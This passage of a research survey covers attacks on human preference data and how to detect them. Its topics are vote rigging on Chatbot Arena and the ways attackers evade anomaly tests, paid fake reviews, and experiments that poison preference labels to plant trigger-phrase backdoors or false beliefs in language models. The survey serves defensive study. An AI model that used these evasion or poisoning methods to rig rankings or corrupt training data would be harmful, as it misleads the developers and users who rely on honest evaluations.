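Votes between evenly matched models don't help much with detection either. If half of past voters chose the second model, another vote for it adds 1.39 to the total, while the threshold rises by about two with every vote. An account could vote for the second model in a thousand such pairs without crossing the threshold. Only votes with a p below about 0.37 move an account toward the threshold in the long run. The site shows more pairs of similar strength because those are the hardest to rank.

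*Chatbot Arena* reports a trial of the test on 25 anomalous and 25 normal users. At the 10% setting, the test flagged 13 anomalous users and one normal user. At the 30% setting, it flagged 21 anomalous users and eight normal ones. If 2% of users were anomalous, only about 5% of those flagged at the 30% setting would be anomalous. The single false alarm at the 10% setting is compatible with a true false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 20%.

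Eight false alarms are more than the formula predicts. Someone whose votes are random draws from past votes should rarely cross the threshold, because most of their votes will have a high p. Genuine users may differ from one another more than the test assumes. The anomalous users had only entered junk prompts, so the trial doesn't measure how well the test catches someone promoting a model. All the normal users had cast at least 50 votes, so they were very different from the typical visitor.

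The researchers also tried more rigorous versions of the test that allow for dependence between the p-values, but those had too little statistical power. *SciArena* (2025), a voting site for answers based on scientific literature, adopted the original test.

### A likelihood test for users

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) worked with Arena's developers on a different test, described in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. They estimate how likely a normal user is to cast each of an account's votes and multiply these probabilities. They then simulate many normal users and flag the account if fewer than 1% have a voting record at least as unlikely.

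Simulating the threshold makes the test more sensitive. Suppose normal users choose the weaker model 20% of the time in each of three battles, and one account chooses it all three times. Only 0.2³, or 0.8%, of simulated users would do the same, so the test flags the account after three votes. Fisher's method needs nine such votes to flag it at the 5% level.

The test responds to unlikely votes, though, so it can miss a campaign for a model that is already popular. Each vote for that model is likely, and a hundred in a row won't make the account look unusual. Counting how often an account votes for each model would catch this pattern, but only in accounts with a fair number of votes.

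Huang and colleagues ran the test on simulated attackers, using public Arena data to represent normal behavior. It could identify attackers who voted at random in battles that didn't include the target model. Attackers who instead voted according to the public ranking in those battles easily avoided detection.

The researchers propose adding random noise to the ratings the site publishes. An attacker who imitates the public ranking copies the noise. The site knows both the true and the published ratings, so it can calculate which better explains an account's votes. In the simulation, more noise made attackers easier to detect but made the published ranking less accurate.

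This method also needs many votes per account. If the true ratings give a model a 55% chance of winning a battle and the published ratings give it 45%, an attacker's average vote raises the odds that the account is following the published ratings by only about 2%. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 would take about 230 votes on such pairs. The site would also have to stop releasing its votes, because anyone who has them can recalculate the true ratings.

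### Raising the cost of an attack

Because a determined attacker can avoid these tests, Huang and colleagues also consider how to make attacks more expensive. They estimate the total cost as

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of recognizing the target

N is the number of actions, and m is the number the site allows per account. The brackets mean rounding up. An action can be a vote or an interaction. An interaction is the submission of a prompt, whether or not a vote follows.

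With no defenses, the first two terms are close to zero. The researchers estimate that the third is at most $440, which is what they would have paid to collect the model responses for their own experiments.

The simulated attack used a record of 1,670,250 real votes from 477,322 users. Moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 false votes but 206,000 interactions, because the target appeared in few of the battles. That is about 66 interactions per vote, and the site can log interactions as well as votes. An account that keeps requesting answers but almost never votes is therefore worth checking, although many genuine visitors probably come just for the free chatbots. Attacks on unpopular models took far fewer votes, with 381 enough to raise the lowest-ranked model by four places.

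A rate limit lowers m. With 100 actions per account, the attack on first place would need 2,060 accounts, which would cost $2,060 at one dollar each. Huang and colleagues suggest setting the limit at a level that most genuine users don't reach, or at the median for those users. But a limit at the median would restrict the most active half of them.

A login requirement raises the attacker's cost per account, since each one needs a separate email address, phone number or social media profile. It adds little work for genuine users, who already have these. But people may vote differently, or stay away, once they are no longer anonymous. The researchers mention this possible shift in the data, which would make the site's older votes a less reliable baseline for tests that compare new votes with past ones.

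The site could also ignore votes on previously used prompts. Huang and colleagues estimate that this would cost an attacker about $2.20 per action, assuming the attacker has to train a new classifier for each prompt. For the attack on first place, that comes to about $453,000 if every interaction needs a new prompt, or $6,900 if only prompts that led to a vote count as used. An attacker probably doesn't need a new classifier for each prompt, though. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained one classifier to recognize many models. On real Arena responses to prompts outside its training data, it identified each of three models correctly in at least 22 of 30 cases. An attacker with such a classifier could use new prompts at almost no extra cost.

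### Filtering suspicious votes

Min and colleagues tested three defenses by adding simulated false votes to about 1.7 million real ones. The simplest defense looks for accounts that make the same choice many times in a row and discards their next 200 votes. It is aimed at attackers who abstain or vote "tie" whenever the target model isn't in the battle. It removed 80% of the rank gain from abstaining attackers, even when the site waited for 100 repetitions. Few honest people would make the same choice 100 times in a row, so false alarms should be rare. But an attacker can avoid the rule by varying the choices or by using each account for fewer than 100 battles.

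Their second defense, Huang and colleagues' likelihood test, detected two of the attack strategies but struggled with a third. Detection of one of the first two fell to 20% when about a fifth of the attacker's votes were ordinary ones, and this reduced the attacker's gain in rank by less than 15%. These attackers also influenced the target's rank through battles between other models, so checking only the votes that involve a suspected model will miss much of such a campaign.

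The third defense filters individual votes rather than accounts, so spreading votes over many accounts doesn't help the attacker. It discards a vote if the losing model's chance of winning, estimated from past ratings, was above a set cutoff. With a 90% cutoff, the two most effective strategies raised the target by nine and ten places. With a 70% cutoff, the strictest tested, they still raised it by six and seven.

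Even this partial protection requires discarding honest votes. Suppose normal voters prefer the stronger of two models 75% of the time. A 70% cutoff discards the other 25% of the votes, and the stronger model then appears to win every battle. This would happen with every pair whose ratings differ by more than about 147 points on Arena's scale. If the site calculated new ratings from the filtered votes, the gaps between models would grow, and the filter would then discard even more votes. A model that early voters had underrated would also have trouble recovering, because the filter would remove many of the votes that could correct its rating. The filter would still let through all false votes between closely matched models.

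### Safeguards and a live check in 2024

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* lists Arena's safeguards as of late 2024: its test for anomalous users, bot detection from Cloudflare and Google, a daily limit on votes from each network address, and filters for low-quality data and very common prompts.

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* reports a test, run on October 13, 2024, of whether a script could get past the live site's bot detection. The script submitted 100 prompts and cast 100 votes, all of which the site accepted. The researchers made every vote a tie to avoid distorting the ranking. Because ties don't favor any model, the test didn't show whether the site would later have removed a campaign of votes for one model.

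The researchers used 55,000 released votes to simulate all the ranking effects they report. When they changed 10% of the votes to favor a target model, each of the three models they tested rose at least four places. Replacing 10% with random votes moved two of the three by five places, one up and one down. Careless voting can therefore distort a ranking about as much as a small attack, and a detector that looks only for favoritism would miss it. The researchers suggest finding careless users by comparing the overall model rankings implied by each person's votes, because people agree more about which models are better overall than about individual answers. This wouldn't work for someone who has voted only three times, since that is too few votes to imply an overall ranking.

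Huang and colleagues reported that by January 2025 Arena was adding more CAPTCHA checks and a login. In a note in the paper, the site's operators said they weren't aware of any attempts to manipulate the ranking. This is weak reassurance because a campaign with few votes per account could easily have passed the site's published test.

### Looking for groups of accounts

All the user tests above need more votes per account than most accounts have. Detectors that look for groups combine the evidence from many accounts. They often represent the accounts as a graph, with a link between any two that behave suspiciously alike. A simple version could use the timestamps, models and voter identifiers that Arena already records:

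1. Describe each vote by the model it favored and the hour in which the person cast it.
2. Link two accounts if at least two of their votes match in both respects.
3. Put all accounts that are connected by links, directly or through other accounts, into one group, and review the largest groups.

Suppose 10,000 genuine accounts cast four votes each in a week, spread evenly over 130 models and 168 hours. Of the roughly 50 million pairs of accounts, only around ten would vote for the same model in the same hour twice by chance. Now add 20 accounts that each vote for the same target in the same four hours. All 190 pairs of these accounts match, so linking matching accounts reveals a group of 20, even if no single account cast an unusual vote.

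The site can then pool the group's votes. If every vote has p = 0.2, one account's four votes give a Fisher total of 12.9, below the 5% threshold of 15.5. The group's 80 votes give 258, above the threshold of 191 for that many votes. The site should calculate the group's total from votes it didn't use to form the group, such as later ones. Otherwise, it would select accounts because they favor the same model and then count the same preference as new evidence against them.

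The rule depends on the accounts voting at the same time. If the 20 accounts voted at random hours during the week, the expected number of links among them would be less than one. Matching by day instead of by hour would find them again, but it would also create several thousand chance links between genuine accounts.

These figures are calculations for an idealized site. The Arena studies tested single accounts and single votes, so they don't show how often a group detector would be right on real voting data. An attacker's accounts would be harder to link if they also voted in battles between other models, because they wouldn't all favor the same one. The site could instead calculate how each account's votes changed every model's rating and look for many accounts that raised the same model's rating.

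### New models and sudden surges

Genuine votes also arrive close together when a popular model comes out. According to *Chatbot Arena*, the site received 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day in the months before January 2024, with spikes when it added models or updated the ranking. Suppose that, in the example above, a tenth of the week's genuine votes favor a new model within three hours of its release. About 500 accounts would cast two or more of those votes, and the rule would join nearly all of them into one group, far larger than the campaign of 20.

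The site could give less weight to a match when many other accounts voted the same way in the same hour. This would remove most of the false links, but also most of the evidence against a campaign that starts on release day. Shared prompts might then help detect the campaign, though genuine fans also copy test questions from one another.

A new model also has no past votes to compare with. The first vote on a new pair always has p = 1 in the site's test, and after nine votes, the lowest possible p is still 0.1. If attackers vote first, their votes become the baseline, and the genuine votes that follow may look anomalous.

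An attack also takes the fewest interactions during the release period, because the site shows new models more often. In the live check, two versions of a model called Yi-Lightning supplied 20% of the responses two days before their release. Each version therefore appeared in about one battle in five, so an attacker promoting it would have needed about five interactions per vote instead of 66. According to Arena's *Our Response*, a reply to critics of its testing policy, the site used to announce models tested before release once they had 2,000 votes, ten times the size of a 200-vote campaign.

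The baseline also shifts for less obvious reasons. Chen and colleagues note that the site changes how often it shows each pair as it adds and retires models, and that the voting public changes too. The AI company Cohere, summarizing an analysis of two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, criticizes the site for showing some developers' models more often than others. That criticism concerns testing policy, not false votes, but uneven sampling makes a simple count of votes per model misleading, since a model may collect many votes in a day because the site showed it often. A detector should therefore compare a model's votes with the number of battles it appeared in.

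These studies provide very little evidence about false alarms. The 25 normal users in the site's own test are the only genuine voters whose prompts someone checked by hand, and the researchers didn't choose them to represent a release day or a surge of newcomers. The 1% false-alarm rate in Huang and colleagues' test is a target that holds only if normal users vote as the simulation assumes. Even then, the test could wrongly flag up to about 4,800 of their 477,322 users. With that many false alarms, if the attack on first place spread its 3,127 votes over about 900 accounts and the test caught them all, only about 16% of the flagged accounts would belong to the attacker.

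A false alarm does less harm here than in paid annotation, because a visitor loses a few votes rather than wages. The site can therefore accept lower precision, as long as the votes it wrongly discards don't mostly favor the same models. If they do, even a small number may matter. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes research on how few judgments must be removed to change the top of a ranking. The most robust ranking, MT-bench, required removing 92 of 3,355 judgments, or 2.74%. The researchers searched for the most influential judgments, so discarding the same share at random would usually have much less effect. But a filter that removes votes for underdogs, or the votes of a new model's first fans, isn't random and could change the ranking more.

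## Purchased and infiltrated markets: detecting paid human feedback

Someone who buys votes gets real people with their own phones, network addresses and habits. They pass CAPTCHAs, move the mouse like anyone else and leave no machine-written text. Each may vote only once or twice, and some may agree with the vote they sold. The vote is false because it was cast for payment, which a click doesn't record. A site therefore has to look for a party with a motive to buy votes, votes that arrive together, and links between the voters.

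Suppose honest voters are evenly split between a start-up's model and a rival, and the start-up pays 60 people to vote for its own. With 1,000 honest votes, the start-up's model wins 560 of 1,060 comparisons, about 1.8 standard deviations above an even split, which is weak evidence of a campaign. Even if the site's operators knew about the campaign, they couldn't tell from these votes alone which 60 of the 560 were bought.

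No public dataset appears to label preference votes on AI outputs as paid or unpaid. Studies of manipulated rankings, such as *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* and *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), simulate false votes. The closest labelled evidence comes from product reviews and social media posts, which also influence rankings in shops and on social networks. Researchers have bought fake reviews, watched sellers buy them, and collected the accounts of people who post for money.

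### Paying people to write false hotel reviews

For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues paid 400 Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to praise one of 20 popular Chicago hotels. The workers were told to imagine they worked in the hotel's marketing department and their boss wanted a realistic fake review. For comparison, the researchers took 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. They left out reviews by first-time reviewers, which seemed more likely to be fake, and matched the lengths of the two sets.

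Three students who judged 160 of the reviews were right 53 to 62% of the time. A text classifier that added up weights for each word and pair of neighboring words reached 89.6% accuracy on hotels it hadn't seen in training. Adding counts of psychological word categories, such as emotion words, raised this to 89.8%, while a classifier that used only parts of speech reached 73.0%. Truthful reviewers wrote more about concrete details such as the bathroom, the floor and the location, while paid writers wrote more about themselves, their husbands and their vacations.

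The best classifier flagged 10.2% of the truthful reviews as fake. If a tenth of all reviews were fake, about half of the reviews it flagged would be truthful.

Ott and colleagues know that the paid reviews are false, but they can't be sure that the TripAdvisor reviews are true. The paid reviews came from Mechanical Turk workers who had probably never stayed at the hotel, while the others came from people who had posted on TripAdvisor before. The classifier may partly have learned to tell these groups apart rather than to detect dishonesty. Its cues also depend on the writer's lack of experience with the hotel, whereas a paid voter can read both chatbot answers before choosing the one they were paid to choose.

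Nearly 12% of the workers in the study took less than a minute, and one submitted 114 words after five seconds. Ott and colleagues suspect that these people started writing before they formally accepted the job, in which case the recorded time is little evidence of how they worked.

### The same method on Yelp

In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) tried the method on a commercial site. Yelp uses a secret algorithm to filter out reviews it considers suspicious, but the public can still read them. The researchers treated filtered reviews as fake and the rest as genuine. Their data covered 85 hotels and 130 restaurants in Chicago, and Yelp had filtered about 14% of the reviews.

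They first repeated the hotel experiment on Ott and colleagues' data and got nearly the same accuracy, then turned to four- and five-star Yelp reviews. All the results below use single words and word pairs, with equal numbers of fake and genuine reviews, so guessing would score 50%.

| Training reviews | Test reviews | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk and TripAdvisor | Same sources, unseen reviews | 88.8% |
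| Yelp filtered and unfiltered | Yelp, popular hotels | 64.9% |
| Mechanical Turk and TripAdvisor | Yelp, the same 20 hotels | 53.1% |
| Mechanical Turk and Yelp unfiltered | Yelp, the same 20 hotels | 54.9% |
| Mechanical Turk and Yelp unfiltered | Yelp, other hotels | 53.2% |

A classifier trained on the paid reviews was almost useless on Yelp. Replacing the TripAdvisor reviews in its training data with unfiltered Yelp reviews raised accuracy by less than two points, so differences between the two sites' ordinary reviewers explain little of the failure. Retraining on Yelp's filtered reviews helped more, but accuracy was still 24 points below the laboratory result.

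Mukherjee and colleagues think the Mechanical Turk workers were bad at faking because they knew little about the hotels and had little to gain. People who write fake reviews for a living, or for their own business, take more care to sound like customers. The researchers compared word frequencies using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of texts use every word equally often and can't exceed 1. The divergence between fake and genuine reviews was 0.274 in the laboratory data and 0.125 in the comparable Yelp hotel reviews. The real gap between these two figures may be smaller, because small samples exaggerate divergence and the laboratory data contain only about a third as many distinct words.

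The researchers then ignored the text and described each reviewer by five habits:

- the most reviews they had posted in one day;
- the share of their ratings that were positive;
- the average length of their reviews;
- how far their ratings were from other people's;
- how similar their most similar reviews were to each other.

These habits alone gave 83.2% accuracy on hotels and 82.8% on restaurants. Adding the words of the reviews raised this to 84.8% and 86.1%. Three-quarters of the people with a filtered review had posted at least six reviews in a single day, while 90% of the others had never posted more than three in a day.

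As usual, the balanced test overstates the detector's precision. Its precision on restaurant reviews was 84% in that test, but the same error rates would give about 47% with Yelp's actual share of filtered reviews.

### Could Yelp's labels be wrong?

The text method may have scored poorly on Yelp only because the labels were wrong. Yelp acknowledges that its filter catches some genuine reviews, and it must also miss some fake ones. A rough calculation shows how many labels would have to be wrong to explain the poor score.

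Suppose the text classifier is still right about the truth 88.8% of the time, and that a share e of Yelp's labels are wrong for reasons unrelated to the wording. Measured against those labels, its accuracy would be

measured accuracy = 0.888 × (1 − e) + 0.112 × e

Random errors in 31% of the labels would explain the retrained classifier's 64.9% accuracy. But the classifier trained on Mechanical Turk reviews should then have scored about 65% too, and it scored 53.1%. Explaining that lower score requires errors in 46% of the labels. At that error rate, no classifier could correctly predict the labels from the text more than 54% of the time, so random errors can't explain both results.

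*Understanding the Yelp review filter* (Kamerer, 2014) compared visible and filtered reviews and found that features of the reviewer strongly predicted filtering, while features of the review itself were unrelated to it. Yelp was much more likely to filter people who reviewed occasionally and had few connections on the site. This can fit with the bursts that Mukherjee and colleagues found, if someone posts six reviews in a day and then loses interest. Occasional reviewers may also write differently from regulars. If the filter systematically mistakes them for paid reviewers, a classifier retrained on Yelp could learn that difference and score 65% without recognizing any paid reviews, while one trained to spot invented hotel stays would find nothing.

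The same problem affects the behavioral results. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect that Yelp's filter uses behavior, in which case their classifier may have partly reconstructed the filter. They left out measures that filtering directly changes, such as friend requests and votes for usefulness, but a filter can still be wrong about people who post often. They also trust the filter because filtered reviews differ in language and behavior, and because Yelp had used it for years. These reasons suggest that the filter is consistent, but they don't show that it is correct.

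The fall from 89% to 53% is good evidence that a detector built on cheap, commissioned fakes can fail on the reviews that a real site removes. It is unknown how much of the fall comes from more skillful fakes and how much from Yelp filtering out honest newcomers. The 83 to 86% figure for behavior measures agreement with Yelp, which may differ from accuracy in finding paid reviewers.

### Accounts from paid-posting sites

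Labels can also come from the people who sell the posts. In *Man vs. Machine* (2014), Wang, Wang and colleagues studied two Chinese websites, ZhuBaJie and SanDaHa, where customers paid people to promote things on Weibo, a social network similar to Twitter. To attract new workers, both sites published records of finished jobs, which included the Weibo accounts used. From 20,416 campaigns, the researchers identified 28,947 paid accounts that were still active. They compared these with accounts whose owners had verified their identity and with a broader sample of active users.

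Many of the obvious signs did not distinguish paid accounts from ordinary ones. More than 75% of the paid accounts had been active for at least a year, and their ratio of followers to accounts followed looked normal. Workers also used automated tools to post harmless messages between paid ones. Interactions were more revealing, since few people replied to these accounts and 66% of the accounts had exchanged comments with at most one other person. Workers also posted in faster bursts than ordinary users and used phones much less.

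A random forest using 35 such features was about 95% accurate. Against the broader sample, it missed 3.4% of paid accounts and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the others. If 1% of all accounts were paid, only about one flag in seven would be correct. Workers with more than 100 jobs were easier to catch. They made up 8.9% of workers but did 90% of the work, and a classifier for this group caught 92% of them with a false positive rate below 0.1%. At the same 1% prevalence, at least 90% of its flags would be correct.

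Wang and colleagues then simulated workers who try to evade detection by replacing some of their account's features with a typical user's values. When workers could test the detector as often as they liked, 20 to 50% escaped by changing one feature, and 99% escaped by changing five. In a more realistic simulation, workers knew what normal accounts look like but not how the detector works. When they changed the 15 features on which they stood out most, up to 98% escaped the weakest of four classifiers, though fewer escaped random forests.

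Retraining reduced the damage. In another simulation, every worker adopted normal patterns in posting software, burst size and timing, and the researchers trained a new random forest on the changed accounts. Its false positive rate fell from 6.2% to 5.8%, and its miss rate rose only from 3.4% to 4.2%. The features that remained, such as real conversations with other people, are harder to fake. But retraining needs fresh labels, which the paid-posting sites control. If a site lists innocent accounts among its workers, a detector trained on its records learns to flag innocent people. With about as many planted accounts as real worker accounts, the random forest's false positive rate rose by more than ten percentage points.

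These labels are more direct than Yelp's because they record jobs that people accepted for money. But they don't show which of an account's posts were paid, and the comparison group may include workers from other markets. The adapting workers were simulated, and real workers might find easier or more effective changes.

### Watching sellers buy reviews on Amazon

In *Detecting fake-review buyers using network structure* (2022), He, Hollenbeck and colleagues took their labels from private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruit reviewers. A reviewer buys the product and posts a five-star review, and the seller then refunds the price through PayPal, sometimes with a commission. To Amazon, this looks like an ordinary purchase and review. Between October 2019 and June 2020, research assistants sampled about 1,500 products from these groups. For comparison, the researchers chose 2,714 competing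 products from the same search results.

The main idea is that sellers who buy reviews recruit from the same limited group of people. Suppose 2,000 people sell reviews and each seller hires 100 of them at random. Two such sellers will share five reviewers on average, compared with about 0.001 for two ordinary products that each have 100 reviewers drawn from ten million customers.

The researchers therefore linked any two products with a reviewer in common and measured each product's position in the network. The most useful measure was the clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of a product's neighbors that are also linked to each other. A product with four neighbors has six such pairs. If five of them share a reviewer, the coefficient is 5/6, or 0.83. The second most useful measure was eigenvector centrality, which is high for products linked to other well-connected products.

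They trained a random forest on 80% of the products and tested it on the rest.

| Features | AUROC | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.890 | 79.7% | 16.1% |
| Ratings, timing and other metadata | 0.874 | 74.8% | 14.2% |
| Review text | 0.857 | 55.9% | 7.1% |
| Images | 0.592 | 34.3% | 20.8% |
| All features | 0.932 | 83.2% | 11.9% |

The network was the best single source by a small margin. Text did better than Hollenbeck's comment in Nautilus' *How can we spot fake product reviews?* might suggest. Hollenbeck said that text-based methods often fail because paid reviewers work hard to sound authentic. One reason for the difference may be that this classifier used all of a product's reviews together, while Ott and colleagues' classifier assessed each review separately. Even with every feature included, if a tenth of products had paid reviews, only about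 44% of the flagged products would actually have them.

He et al. argue that network features are hard to manipulate because a seller can't easily find reviewers outside the market. This is plausible, but they didn't test it against sellers who try to do so. The size of the effect may also depend on the sample, since more than a third of the products came from the Facebook groups, which gave known buyers many chances to share reviewers with one another.

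To see whether the pattern holds more widely, the researchers grouped about 65,000 home and kitchen products by network position and metadata, without using labels. Two of the 20 groups held 3.4% of the products but about 70% of the suspected buyers. The researchers' own classifier identified those suspects using many of the same features, so the result shows that the pattern exists in a larger catalog but doesn't confirm that those sellers bought anything.

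The labels also apply to products, not individual reviews. A product whose seller bought 50 reviews may also have 500 honest ones, and the seller of a comparison product may have bought reviews somewhere else.

### When the reviewer uses a chatbot

All four datasets predate ChatGPT, and some of their signals would change if paid reviewers used chatbots. Concrete details marked truthful hotel reviews, but a chatbot can easily invent a small bathroom on the ninth floor of a hotel the reviewer never visited. Detectors of machine-generated text might catch some of these reviews, though other tests have found that they lose accuracy on new models and domains. They would also flag reviews by honest customers who used a chatbot to tidy up their writing.

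Shared reviewers can be detected however the reviews are worded, so that signal should survive as long as sellers recruit from the same pool. A chatbot saves each reviewer time, and if that lets one person write for more sellers, the links between those sellers become denser and easier to see.

### Which of these signals preference data could contain

A requester with hired annotators and a public voting site could each reproduce some of this evidence.

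| Signal | Hired annotators | Public voting site |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts of activity | Yes | Yes |
| Account age and history | Yes | Only with a login |
| Several people judging the same item | Yes, if the requester arranges it | Rarely |
| Text | Rationales | Prompts |
| Conversations with other users | No | No |
| Payment by an interested party | No | No |

Bursts of activity are easy to measure but can have innocent causes, such as the release of a popular model. Account age is a weaker signal than it seems, since most of the paid Weibo accounts were over a year old. A rule against new accounts would mostly exclude honest newcomers, as Yelp's filter may do. Weibo workers would have found real conversations hard to fake, but a site where people only vote has no conversations to check.

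The shared-reviewer network would also need to change. Amazon's customers choose what to review, so an unusual overlap in reviewers between two products can be a sign of paid reviews. Any two popular models on Arena will share thousands of voters because the site chooses which models people compare. A site could link two models when unusually many accounts favor both more than other voters do. This might reveal a group that had worked for both companies, but only if its members kept the same accounts and voted more often than most Arena visitors.

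Hired annotators usually don't choose their comparisons either, so detection depends on how they answer the ones they share. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022), a survey of research on crowd work, describes a detector that represents workers in a network, summarizes each worker's position as a list of numbers, and uses a classifier on these lists to look for workers who collude. The detector could find annotators who act together, but it couldn't show that anyone had paid them to favor a particular model.

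Outside researchers have even less data. Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns*, note that regulators and other outsiders usually can't see the private data that platforms use to find fake reviews. Similarly, an outsider can search Arena's public log for suspicious surges but can hardly follow one voter over time.

Payment for votes takes place outside the voting site, in a private message or a PayPal account, and the only way to see it is to take part in the market. Lee (2014), in *The Dark Side of Micro-Task Marketplaces*, studied Fiverr, a site where people sell small services, and built a classifier that recognized offers of online manipulation with 97.35% accuracy. Lee also bought some of these services and found that existing security systems didn't detect them well. A voting site could similarly offer money for votes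 on a decoy model, record which accounts respond, and delete their votes before they affect the ranking. This would produce the labelled votes that research now lacks, although it would catch only people willing to work for a stranger.

An advertisement for votes also doesn't prove who placed it. He et al. warn that if Amazon banned every seller caught with fake reviews, sellers might buy fake reviews for their competitors. They suggest lowering a suspected seller's position in search results instead, which removes the benefit of buying reviews and does less harm than a ban if the seller is innocent. A voting site could similarly discard the suspicious votes and keep the model in the ranking.

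## Training experiments: what missed feedback does and what data filters catch

False preferences that detectors miss go into training with the rest. To measure their effect, researchers alter part of a public preference dataset, train a model on it, and compare that model with one trained on the original data. They know exactly which records they altered, but they mostly use small open models and choose the false preferences themselves. The results therefore show what false feedback can do but don't measure how much damage real annotators have done.

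### Random, targeted and copied labels

Randomly flipped labels mostly weaken the preferences a reward model learns. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time, which is a lead of 2.2 points in the Bradley-Terry model. If someone flips 10% of the labels at random, A wins 82% of the recorded comparisons and its lead shrinks to 1.5 points. A stays ahead until half of the labels are flipped.

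Reversing a preference takes far fewer targeted flips than random ones, because targeted flips all push in the same direction. Suppose 200 of 10,000 comparisons concern one company's product, and people chose the more critical answer in 120 of them. Flipping 50 of those 120 labels changes only 0.5% of the dataset, but it leaves the critical answer preferred in 70 of the 200 comparisons. Flipping 50 labels at random across the whole dataset would change about one of the 200.

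An early experiment, *RLHFPoison* (2023), tested a targeted attack called RankPoison. The simulated attacker was an annotator who could change labels but not prompts or responses, and who wanted the trained model to give longer answers, which cost more when companies charge by the token. The researchers flipped 5% of the labels in a harmlessness dataset and trained a small Llama model. RankPoison picked flips that would favor length without doing much harm to safety. A comparison version picked flips at random from pairs in which people had preferred the shorter answer, so its flips also favored length. The last column shows RankPoison after a filter removed suspicious labels based on their training loss, the penalty a reward model receives for contradicting a label.

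| | No flips | Random flips | RankPoison | RankPoison, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 63.1 | 73.5 | 85.6 | 76.8 |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 13.7% | 9.9% | 12.0% |
| Reward model's accuracy on safety | 69.9% | 69.9% | 69.0% | 69.9% |

The reward model's accuracy hardly moved in any version, even though random flips nearly doubled the share of harmful answers, so a requester who checked only that accuracy would have noticed nothing. The filter removed about 40% of the extra length but left the model more harmful than it was without filtering. One likely reason is that the attack tended to flip labels on close comparisons. If a reward model scores two responses equally, the penalty is 0.69 whichever one the label favors, so the penalty can't reveal a false label. *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, an earlier version of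 the same paper by Wang, Wu and colleagues, reports that flipping 1% of the labels did not lengthen the answers and that RankPoison needed to flip at least 3%.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 22 open models. One attack altered 3% of the comparisons to make a model mention a chosen company or political subject whenever a prompt ended with a certain phrase. Averaged over four subjects, the rate of mentions rose by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models were not reliably safer. Nearly all the models behaved almost normally when the phrase was absent, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the change. An annotator couldn't carry out this attack, because it requires editing the responses. A second attack, on 5% of another dataset, mainly swapped the preferred and rejected responses but also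 changed the prompts. This attack is closer to what visitors to a voting site can do, since they write their own prompts.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) similarly reports that with 10% of the comparisons altered, models became more likely to criticize AI when nobody had asked for an opinion, while training still improved their score on an ordinary benchmark. The effect carried over only partly to new prompts.

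Unlike random or targeted flips, labels copied from a chatbot are mostly right, so they add little noise, but they reproduce the chatbot's biases. In the earlier example, the chatbot chooses the longer of two close answers 80% of the time, while people do so half the time. If copies replace 20% of the labels, the longer answer wins 56% of these comparisons, and the reward model learns a small bonus for length, even though the honest annotators showed no preference for it.

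None of the attacks above used copied labels. The closest evidence is *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, in which openly machine-made preferences worked about as well as human ones. But that study used one source of labels at a time, so it doesn't show how a hidden minority of copied labels would change which outputs a model favors.

### Manipulated feedback buttons

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated a user who could only write prompts and click thumbs up or down. They mixed 200 manipulated ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the mix with KTO, a method that learns from ratings of single responses. Before the attack, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal over a true one 5% of the time. Afterward, it did so 51% or 65% of the time, depending on how the user had worded the prompts. For false financial news, the rate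 rose from 34% to about 81%. The model's scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same.

Adding honest ratings gave little protection. With 100 manipulated ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. A requester who tolerates suspicious feedback because it makes up only 1% of the data would have let this attack through.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. The model kept its original answers about the animal and the news in every test with up to 5,000 ratings, even when 40% of them were manipulated. When half of 10,000 ratings were manipulated, it gave false answers 16% of the time. Insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended answers after only 200 manipulated ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that strengthening something a model already does is easier than overturning what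 it knows.

The training method also mattered. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a language model on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Under DPO, the false statement about the animal appeared in 11% of choices and 5% of open-ended answers. The researchers call this comparable to KTO, but these figures are far lower than KTO's.

The researchers did not test a filter. Two hundred approvals of the same odd claim from one account should be easy to find if the company counts ratings by account and topic before it removes user IDs. If the user spread the approvals over 200 accounts, the company would have to look for groups of accounts that act together, as a voting site does.

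### What data-cleaning filters remove

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. Three of the main approaches use a model to decide which labels are unreliable:

- A language-model judge, here GPT-4o, scores both responses. The filter flags the label if the rejected response scores higher.
- Reward-gap filtering trains eight reward models on the dataset itself and averages r(chosen) − r(rejected), the difference between their scores for the two responses. It flags the comparisons with the smallest gaps, from 10% to 40% of the data.
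- Voting uses six public reward models and flags a label if more than half of them, or in a stricter version all of them, prefer the rejected response.

The remaining methods use rules of thumb, such as keeping only the most complex prompts. After flagging a label, a filter can remove the comparison or flip the label.

People labeled some of the benchmark's four datasets, and a language model labeled UltraFeedback. Yeh and Li trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on each cleaned dataset and had a separate reward model score its answers. Higher average scores are better, but scores are comparable only within a column.

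| Filter | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
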